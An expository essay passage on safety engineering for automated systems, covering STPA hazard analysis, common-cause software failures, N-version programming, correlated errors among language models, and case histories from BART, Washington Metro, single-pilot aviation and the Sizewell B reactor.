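The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended a systematic hazard analysis for new systems of this kind and mentioned two established methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst works out how each part could fail and what the consequences would be. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

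Nancy Leveson, one of the Therac-25 investigators, objects that both methods focus on broken parts, while many accidents happen when every part works as designed. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* treats accidents as failures of control. In the corresponding method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. The following example applies STPA to an invented door controller on a driverless train.

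The analyst first names the losses to prevent, here the death or injury of a passenger, and then the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to such a loss:

- The doors are open while the train is moving.
- The doors are open where there is no platform.
- A door closes on somebody, or the train leaves with somebody caught in it.
- Passengers cannot get out in an emergency.

Each hazard becomes a requirement, for example that the doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

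The next step is a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. In this example, the driving software reports when the train has stopped at a platform. The door controller commands the motors to open or close the doors. Sensors report whether the doors are shut and whether anything is blocking them. Once every door is shut, the controller signals to the driving software that the train may leave. Control-room staff can order the doors open in an emergency.

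The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways.

| | Order to open | Order to close |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Smoke fills the train and the doors stay shut | The train moves off with its doors open |
| Given when unsafe | The doors open between stations | The doors close on a passenger |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doors open just before the train stops | The doors close only after the train has started |
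| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doors open halfway and a wheelchair can't get through | The doors keep pushing on a trapped arm |

The last step is to look for causes. The doors might open just before the train stops if the wheels lock on wet rails, because the wheel sensor reads zero while the train is still sliding. The driving software then reports that the train has stopped, and the door controller opens the doors, although nothing has broken. The designers could require a second measurement of speed that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as radar.

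A safety requirement may itself endanger passengers when there is smoke on a train. If the train has stopped just short of a platform, a rule against opening the doors there will keep the passengers inside. An attendant could see that the smoke was the greater danger, but the designers of an automated train have to decide in advance when the doors may open away from a platform and who can order it.

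In the Yokohama case, an STPA analyst would have asked when an order to accelerate could be unsafe, and one answer is "when the train has no direction set". The analyst would then have found the missing line in the specification, but only if they also knew that the motors keep their last direction setting.

### Comparing the methods

Leveson reports that STPA has found the dangerous scenarios that older methods found and others they missed, particularly ones involving software. By her account, experts in a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute applied several methods to a real nuclear plant design, and only the STPA team found a sequence of events that had already happened at a plant. These results are encouraging, but Leveson developed STPA and has an interest in its success.

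In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner asked 21 students to apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including a train door controller. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system and found similar results from both. The advantage of STPA therefore probably depends on the system and the analysts. The number of scenarios is also a weak measure, because a scenario that would kill 100 people counts the same as one that would bruise a passenger.

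STPA doesn't produce a failure rate either. Once someone has recognized that train doors could open during a slide, the railway can guard against it, but it still has to find out how often slides happen.

A more serious objection is that no method can show that its list is complete. STPA's four questions cover every way a command can be unsafe, but people draw up the lists of hazards, commands and causes, and can leave something out of any of them. The Japan Transport Safety Board similarly notes that a design review team can meet many times without noticing that it has missed a subject. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose another set of questions, for teams of people and AI, and state that it isn't exhaustive. They recommend looking at each interaction from several perspectives because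 one may reveal what another misses.

Comparing the findings of two separate teams can give a rough estimate of how many dangerous scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 24 in common (invented figures). The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If its 30 are also 60 per cent of all scenarios, the total is 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four remain unfound. This calculation assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Engineers with the same training and the same documents are likely to overlook the same things, in which case they have missed more than four.

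Designers can also reduce how much they need to foresee. A lock that holds the doors shut whenever the train is moving protects passengers whatever caused the order to open, just as the Therac-20's interlocks worked without anyone knowing about the software error. Engineers need to identify the hazard but not all its causes, and there are far fewer hazards than causes. They still have to identify the hazards correctly, because a lock that can't release on a stopped train would trap passengers in a fire.

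## The same fault in every copy

When a railway installs the same program on every train, every copy has the same errors. How much this matters depends largely on whether the copies fail at the same time.

In a hypothetical comparison, the drivers of 1,000 trains each make a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. Copies of one program drive another 1,000 trains. On one day in 1,000, the control centre sends a message that the program can't handle, and every copy fails.

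| | Independent drivers | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| A very bad day | 7 or more failures, about once in 33 years | 1,000 failures, about once in 2.7 years |
| Chance of a first year without a failure | Practically none | 69% |

The averages are equal, but the risk is equal only if harm grows in proportion to the number of failures. A railway can send a relief driver to one stranded train, but it doesn't have enough relief drivers for 1,000 of them. Waymo's remote staff had the same difficulty in the San Francisco blackout, when too many cars sent requests for help at once.

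The shared program will probably also have the better record, at least at first. After a perfect year, the railway can report 365,000 train-days without a failure, even though the true failure rate is one day in 1,000. An analyst who treats these train-days as independent trials and applies the rule of three will conclude that a train fails on at most one day in about 122,000. But every train received the same messages, so the railway has run only 365 independent trials, and the rule gives a limit of about one day in 122.

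This mistake is easy to make because a large fleet often does provide more evidence. For example, the program might fail when a child runs onto the track. Different trains encounter that situation at different times, so each case is separate evidence about the fault. A larger fleet adds much less evidence about faults that a single event can trigger in every train at once.

### Backups that run the same program

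A backup protects against a fault only if it doesn't have the same fault. If two copies of a program run on separate computers, one can keep working when a chip in the other computer breaks, but an input that one copy can't handle will usually make the other fail too.

This happened in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs most of the service, used a program to convert airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers could use. That morning the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, with a route that included two places with the code DVL, one in North Dakota and one in northern France. The plan did not list the exact point where the flight would leave British airspace, so the program searched for a later point on the route. It found the code DVL but matched it to the place in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before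 it reached Britain.

The program could not process a route that left the country before entering it. Its designers had made it stop in such cases to avoid giving controllers unreliable data. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped as well, all within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, and this was so slow that NATS had to limit traffic. Engineers took about six hours to restore the system. A review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, estimated that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers.

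The failure caused delays but no accident, because controllers could keep flights safe by handling fewer of them. NATS said the program had processed more than 15 million flight plans in about five years without this problem. But by the rule of three, 15 million successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 5 million plans. At about 3 million plans a year, that could mean an outage every 20 months.

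Identical backups can still help with some software faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. This setup survived 82 per cent of failures caused by software, because many of them depended on the exact state of one machine and the other was in a different state. The identical backup at NATS did not help, because the flight plan alone was enough to stop both copies.

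### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common-cause failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. If each unit fails with probability *Q*, a fraction *β* of those failures comes from a shared cause and the rest are independent. For a main unit and one backup, the probability that both fail is about:

[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

With *Q* = 0.01 and no shared causes, both units fail together once in 10,000 demands. If *β* is 0.05, the second term alone is 0.0005, or five in 10,000. Shared causes then cause most of the pair's failures, though only a twentieth of each unit's.

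Adding more units helps very little. The four-channel reactor protection described earlier would miss about four demands in a million if its channels failed independently. With a *β* of 0.05, it would miss about 500 in a million. A fifth or sixth channel would leave that figure almost unchanged, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 estimate *β* with a checklist that covers matters such as how far the units are separated and whether they use different designs, so the estimate relies heavily on judgement. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group, as PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* explains. In practice, a badly trained technician might damage only two pumps out of four. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments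 of commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which give separate probabilities for losing two, three or all of the units.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. In N-version programming, several such programs run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

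Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

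Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

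Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Other students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. That angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

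Voting still helped. The table gives the average failure rate for all possible groups of three from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. The last row is calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | About 700 |
| Three programs with a majority vote | About 40 |
| Three programs, if they had failed independently | About 1 |

Three programs therefore did much better than one, but not nearly as well as the simple calculation predicts. These results are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

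### The dispute over the experiment

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, with too little testing. They said that a properly managed project would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

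In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The newer UCLA study had counted identical faults but, as far as they could find, had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults can miss shared failures. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had meanwhile tested 20 other programs and also found that they did not fail independently.

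The reply is convincing on the main point, which is that programs written separately can't be assumed to fail independently. Anyone who claims that theirs do must prove it. The critics could still be right that better methods would reduce shared faults. Students wrote the programs, which averaged only 554 lines, so the experiment can't show how often professional teams would fail together on a large system, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that it could. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, still described the question as open in a 2005 paper with two colleagues, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

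More testing may not remove the shared faults either. The reply cites a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. This is plausible, because the person who writes the tests may also overlook a case that several programmers missed.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the probability that a program, chosen at random from all those that programmers might write, fails on a particular input. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability *θ*².

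To find how often both fail in operation, an analyst averages *θ*² over all the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence would predict.

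Suppose that two programs each fail with probability 0.1 on the same 1 per cent of inputs and never fail on the rest (invented figures). Each program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³). If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million inputs. But both can fail only on that 1 per cent, where they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The overall probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 inputs, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

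If the first program fails, the input is probably hard. The chance that the second program also fails then rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, even though neither team copied the other.

The formula explains the effect but rarely gives a number for a real project, because estimating *θ* would require many versions of the same program. For very reliable systems, testing cannot provide that number either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure, as Butler and Finelli (1991) note in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

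Designers can try to make different inputs hard for different programs. They might require the teams to use different programming languages, or have one program calculate a train's speed from its wheels and another from radar. A later model by Littlewood and Miller replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both kinds of program. If different inputs are hard for each, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, two programs whose hard inputs did not overlap would never fail together.

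Differently written programs are especially useful if the system has a safe state. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A failure of one program could then delay trains but not endanger them, as long as the other was right.

But programs written from the same specification inherit its errors, however different they are. When Boeing designed the 777, it decided against separately written software because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help them find errors in the requirements. Airbus chose separately written software for the A320. There is no good evidence on which choice was safer, because both aircraft have had very few accidents that anyone attributes to flight-control software.

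### One fault across a fleet

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. A recent version of the computer's software had left it vulnerable. Some researchers doubted that the Sun was the cause, because solar radiation had been unremarkable that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from further away.

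On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet, needed work before they flew passengers again. The European regulator warned that, in the worst case, a sudden movement of the elevators could overload the aircraft's structure. On most aircraft, engineers reinstalled the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

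All these aircraft shared a weakness, but a stray particle would normally affect only one at a time. The failures would therefore have been spread over months or years, and investigators had time to respond after the first. A severe solar storm could have been much worse, because it would have exposed many aircraft to radiation on the same day. The A320's computers have different designs, which protects the aircraft against losing them all at once. But if Airbus's explanation is right, this did not prevent one computer from briefly moving the elevators the wrong way.

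On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in California caused short circuits on high-voltage power lines. Just before noon, one of these triggered the same fault at 26 solar developments at once, cutting their output by about 1,200 megawatts, roughly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Solar farms feed power into the grid through electronic devices called inverters. The short circuit briefly distorted the grid's voltage, and many inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from the distorted signal. They were set to disconnect immediately at that level. The real frequency never fell below about 59.8 hertz, close to the normal 60. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to this error. Most of the rest came from inverters that stopped supplying power because the voltage had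 fallen too low.

The grid coped with the loss. But grid operators keep reserves mainly to cover the failure of their largest generators, and they had not expected dozens of solar farms to behave like one large generator. They could not have predicted this from a reliability figure for each farm, however accurate.

### When AI models make the same mistakes

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this again. But if one model writes all the versions, it may have trouble with the same parts of the task each time.

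Using models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

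This is a problem for any system that takes a vote, because two models that make the same mistake can outvote a third that is right. It also affects systems in which one model checks another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

These studies used test questions, so they don't measure how often two AI controllers would fail together on a railway. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. Still, the results are a good reason to measure shared failures before relying on a second model as a backup.

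A person may be a better check on an AI than another AI is. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people and AI miss different hazards in laboratories, because an AI doesn't get tired or stop noticing a familiar danger. In Radpour's example, a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and an AI catches 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent.

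That calculation assumes that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Suppose half the hazards are obvious and half are obscure (invented figures again). The person misses 5 per cent of the obvious ones and 35 per cent of the obscure ones, and the AI misses 10 and 50 per cent. Their overall miss rates are unchanged, but together they now miss 9 per cent. If the person starts to trust the AI and looks less carefully, that figure will rise. The AI is still useful, since the person alone would miss 20 per cent, but its benefit is smaller than the multiplication suggests.

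### People share faults, and software is easier to fix

The opening comparison idealises drivers by treating them as independent. Real drivers learn from the same manuals and instructors and work under the same timetable. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake as a crew at another plant two years earlier. Even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs failed on the same inputs because programmers who had never met had misunderstood the same things.

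A small correlation is enough to matter in a large group. If *n* people each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is:

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the 1,000 drivers fail independently, the variance is about 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 11, which makes bad days more common and worse. For identical copies that always fail together, *ρ* is 1 and the variance is about 1,000. People are therefore somewhere between the two fleets in the comparison, probably much closer to the independent one.

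Software also has a large advantage after a failure, because engineers can correct every copy. In the opening comparison, the program fails for the first time after 1,000 days on average. If engineers then fix it permanently, the total stays at 1,000 failures. The drivers will also have made about 1,000 mistakes by then, but they will keep making about 365 a year, reaching about 3,650 after ten years. Retraining might improve the drivers, but it takes longer and people forget. The shared program is the better choice here if the railway can survive 1,000 failures in one day, but a later correction would not make up for a failure that made all 1,000 trains crash.

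A correction can also miss related faults. After the Blue Cut fire, engineers added a delay so that inverters would not disconnect over a momentary frequency reading. In October 2017, another California fire caused short circuits. NERC found no repeat of the frequency error, but the grid still lost about 900 megawatts of solar power for other reasons.

Updates can spread a fault. The A320's weakness came with a new version of its software, and most airlines removed it by going back to the old version. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Companies can limit this danger by updating a few machines first and waiting before they update the rest. When an update corrects a dangerous fault, waiting leaves the other machines at risk for longer, so an urgent repair may deserve a faster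 release than a new feature.

A railway could also divide its fleet between two different programs. If each program failed on one day in 1,000, a failure would typically stop 500 trains instead of 1,000, but failures would happen about twice as often. The railway would have to maintain both programs, and each would build up its operating record half as quickly. In return, the railway could usually keep half its trains running while engineers repaired the others.

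## How railways, aviation and nuclear power decided on automation

Splitting a fleet between two programs is one of many precautions, and no railway can try them all before choosing. Railways, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators have made such choices for more than fifty years, usually with incomplete evidence. They have differed in how much proof they asked for and in what they kept as a fallback.

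### BART and the Fremont accident

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened near San Francisco in September 1972. It was one of the first railways designed for computers to drive the trains, with an attendant on board. Three BART engineers had warned that the contractor was not testing the control system properly. When their managers did not act, the engineers took their concerns to a board member, and BART fired them in March 1972.

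On 2 October, three weeks after the opening, a train failed to stop at Fremont, the end of the line. Friedlander (1975), in *Transportation*, traces the accident to the failure of a crystal oscillator, a component that sets an electrical frequency. The control equipment then produced the wrong speed command, and the train sped up when it should have slowed. It ran into a sand pile that BART had put there for such an emergency.

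Many faults in train control equipment stop the train because they leave it without a valid command, but this one produced a valid command that was wrong. The dismissed engineers had criticised BART's testing in general and had not singled out the oscillator, so the accident supports that criticism more than it confirms a particular prediction.

Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* describes a later report by the research organisation Battelle that identified a more serious problem. Under some conditions, several circuits could fail together and leave a train undetected, and the next train could then run into it.

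BART kept automatic driving but ran its trains far apart while engineers worked on the problem. On the advice of an expert panel, it then added a backup that cost about a million dollars. The backup keeps each stretch of track marked as occupied until the train is detected in the next stretch, so if the system stops detecting a train, the track where it was last detected stays closed to other trains.

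Maintenance was difficult too. When equipment failed in service, technicians at first found nothing wrong with it about half the time. BART still uses much of the original design, and an official quoted in Richmondside's *Outdated control system caused BART shutdown* (2025) calls it "very safe, but it's not efficient". The system detects which stretch of track a train is on but not where on that stretch, so BART has to leave long gaps between trains. The design also protects trains from each other much better than it protects people on the track. In October 2013, a train under automatic control killed two people inspecting the line near Walnut Creek.

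### Washington's Metro

Washington's Metro opened in 1976 with two automatic systems. Automatic train protection detects trains and limits their speed to keep them apart. Automatic train operation drives within that limit and stops at stations, while an operator sits in the cab. A train may miss its platform if the driving system has a fault, but a fault in the protection system can cause a collision.

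During a snowstorm in January 1996, an automatically driven Metro train ran past the platform at Shady Grove on slippery rails and hit a parked train in the yard beyond. The collision killed the operator of the moving train. Metro had recently stopped operators from routinely driving by hand. Investigators questioned that decision, and whether the trains could brake as well as the control system's designers had assumed.

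The protection system failed on 22 June 2009. Metro detects trains with track circuits, which pass a current through the rails and register a train when its wheels connect the two rails. Near Fort Totten station, a faulty circuit did not register a stationary train. The following train received commands to proceed, although according to the NTSB the system should have given it a speed that kept the two trains apart. Its operator braked when the stationary train came into view, but too late to prevent a collision that killed her and eight passengers.

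Metro immediately ended automatic driving, but the hazard remained until it found and replaced the faulty equipment. Operators driving by hand follow speed commands that depend on the same track circuits. They may look ahead more carefully than operators who are only supervising, but they would still have to see the stationary train in time. Metro already had a test that would have revealed the fault, but crews had not used it after recent work on the circuit. A backup like BART's would probably have stopped the following train.

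Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* notes that automatic driving was ultimately found not to be at fault. Metro still left it off for 15 years, partly because it had other safety problems to deal with. Operators had accidents during that time. In October 2019, an operator ran an empty train into another empty train near Farragut West.

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, and trains soon began to overrun their platforms. The first two columns of the table come from the *Automatic Train Operations Update* that WMATA, Metro's operating authority, presented in 2025, and the daily rates are calculated from them.

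| Period | Red Line overruns | Overruns a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 2.6 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 2.2 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 1.6 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 0.6 |

When operators drove by hand in 2023, the entire network had 144 overruns, or about 0.4 a day, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. Automatic driving was therefore worse at stopping trains in the right place, at least at first. Its daily rate of overruns fell by about three quarters in under four months, but one line was still having more overruns than the whole network had in 2023.

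WMATA traced the problem to one series of cars, which were falsely detecting the trackside markers that trains use to determine their position. It stressed that the fault did not affect train protection. Some overruns were as short as a foot, so their number is a poor measure of the risk of a serious accident, but it was a useful sign that the equipment was not working as expected.

The independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission had to approve each stage. It set conditions for the next two lines, including a standard process for reviewing overruns (Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting*, 2025). In April the commission said that nobody could rely on the system to stop trains at fixed locations. It approved the expansion a month later, after Metro officials argued that automatic driving was safer and more efficient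 than manual (WTOP, *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow*, 2025). The two new lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, ten fewer than the Red Line had at the same stage (Trains, *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns*, 2025). By the end of June, Metro was using automatic driving on every line.

Running through a red signal is rarer than an overrun and much more dangerous. METRO Magazine reports Metro's claim that it had no red signal violations after the Red Line returned to automatic driving. That claim can only apply to trains being driven automatically. In April 2025, an operator on the Silver Line, where automatic driving had not yet returned, passed a red signal and ran through a set of points, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W-0419 Red Signal Overrun Eastern Market Station* (2026). The commission's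 *W-0414 W-0415 Improper Vehicle Movement events* (2026) reports that a month earlier a Red Line operator had switched to manual driving without permission and moved without speed commands, and that Metro was late in reporting this.

These incidents are a reasonable argument for automatic driving, but directly comparing the safety records of the two modes would be unfair. Operators still drive in yards, in severe weather, past failed signals and when trains in both directions share one track. Manual driving will therefore have a worse record per mile even if operators are as good as the software. Operators will also have less practice, and may lose some of the skill these situations demand.

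### Airliners with two pilots or one

Many large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines and electrical systems. As manufacturers automated that work, they proposed eliminating the position. The FAA approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two in August 1980. The pilots' union ALPA objected and nearly walked out, and President Reagan asked a task force to review the decision and the plans for the coming Boeing 757 and 767.

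In July 1981, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Airlines had already flown smaller jets with two pilots for about 15 years, which gave the task force an advantage that is rare in decisions about automation. Some American airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three crew members under agreements with the union, while others flew it with two.

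Airlines then moved to two-pilot crews one aircraft type at a time, eventually including the largest long-haul jets. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has since fallen severalfold. Collision warnings, engines, training and weather forecasting also improved, so the fall doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer made flying safer. But such a large fall would be hard to explain if the change had made flying much more dangerous.

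The union now defends the two-pilot crew it once opposed. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues against reducing the number of pilots further. The union's mistake in 1981 is not evidence that it is wrong this time, because a flight engineer's work could go to machines and the two pilots, who could still check each other, while a single pilot has nobody in the cockpit to do that.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two versions of the idea, one in which a single pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and one with only one pilot on board. EASA's test for the first version was whether it would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots throughout.

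In 2025, EASA's research project concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in today's cockpits (AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025). The evidence included the *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Unresolved problems included how to detect that the pilot has fallen ill or asleep, how quickly a resting colleague can think clearly after waking, and who will notice the pilot's mistakes. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

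A rule of thumb from aviation medicine shows how much work the second pilot does. Doctors have often let a pilot fly in a two-person crew if the risk of sudden incapacity is no more than 1 per cent a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rule assumes that only a tenth of the flight is critical, and that the other pilot fails to recover from one in 100 incapacities in that time:

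1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁹ per hour

With only one pilot on board, incapacitation at any point in the flight could be fatal. To reach the same figure, an automatic system would have to detect the problem and land the aircraft, failing no more than about once in 1,000 times. By the rule of three, engineers could support that with about 3,000 tests without a failure, if the tests were realistic. Testing for the mistakes that a second pilot would have noticed is much harder, because many of them never appear in a report.

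EASA found the evidence too weak to show that flying with one pilot is safe enough, though it did not find that it is dangerous. Weak evidence seems a sensible reason to wait, particularly since the 1981 task force could draw on years of airline service and EASA had no comparable record for large airliners.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

Sizewell B in Suffolk, which began generating electricity in 1995, was the first British reactor to rely on computers for its primary protection system. A minister told Parliament in 1989 that this system would protect against all faults, and that a second system, without computers, would cover the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Both systems used the two-out-of-four voting described earlier, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992).

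Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains why a reactor needs both. Regulators typically want all releases of radioactive material together to happen less than about once in a million years. The more frequent faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. The protection may therefore fail on only about one demand in ten million:

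10 demands a year × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ releases a year

Engineers can't justify a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ for a single system, however many identical channels it has, because a common cause can make all the channels fail together. Two systems can reach 10⁻⁷ if they are different enough for engineers to multiply their failure probabilities, for example 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴. A single system that fails once in 1,000 demands is enough for a fault that happens only once in 1,000 years, so the second system didn't have to protect against the rarest faults.

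The owner, Nuclear Electric, could not run the reactor until the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted its safety case, a written argument that the plant is safe. In 1991, the inspectorate judged that very thorough evidence could justify a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the software, but that demonstrating 10⁻⁵ was impracticable. The safety case eventually relied on a less demanding figure, 10⁻³. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, explains that the exact figure had little effect on the plant's overall risk because the plant had enough other protection.

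To support the claim, engineers reviewed the design and the code, and the buyer checked the software with about as much effort as the developer had spent. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts also examined the finished program with mathematical tools. Others checked that the code in the memory chips matched the reviewed code.

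In January 1993, the British Computer Society's specialists on safety-critical software wrote that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and asked for a stronger wired backup. Nuclear Electric replied that its safety case did not require the software to work perfectly (Wilkie, 1993, *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*). According to The Independent, advisers to the Health and Safety Executive also feared that the backup might be insufficient.

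Another dispute was about testing. Engineers ran the system on simulated faults, but some experts wanted each kind of fault to appear in the simulations about as often as it would in operation. The results would then have given a direct estimate of the failure probability, and 3,000 tests without a failure would have been enough to support a figure of 10⁻³. The assessors, including the regulator, were satisfied without this. The study group, which Littlewood chaired and Bainbridge belonged to, found no objective way to decide who was right. The critics had the better case, because their tests would have replaced a judgement about quality with a measurement, and 3,000 tests are not too many for a reactor.

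Canada did run such tests at its Darlington plant. Each reactor there had two different computer systems to shut it down, and engineers understood each system to have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. Welbourne reports about 10,000 successful shutdowns in response to random simulated faults. By the rule of three, that supports a failure probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the 10⁻⁴ figure needed other evidence as well. The Canadian regulator had asked for much of this evidence only when the systems were nearly finished, which made it very laborious to produce. Engineers then could not feasibly show that any later change to the software was safe, and the regulator could not approve changes.

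Britain's cautious work on Sizewell was also very expensive for the modest reliability that the assessors accepted, according to the study group. However, if the software fails to respond to one of the more common faults, a system that doesn't run the same program can still shut the reactor down.

Sizewell B has run for more than 30 years. In 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over from the inspectorate, accepted all the engineering parts of the plant's ten-yearly safety review but found that the operator had not reviewed parts of the safety case systematically enough (ONR, 2025). The plant's record is weak evidence of the software's failure probability. If the reactor had needed protection once a year (an invented figure) and the system had always responded, 30 successes would support only the claim that it fails in no more than one in ten demands.

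### What it cost to wait for positive train control

American railways took half a century to adopt positive train control, which could have prevented many fatal accidents. It leaves the driver in charge but stops the train if it is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a work zone. The NTSB first recommended such a system after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969.

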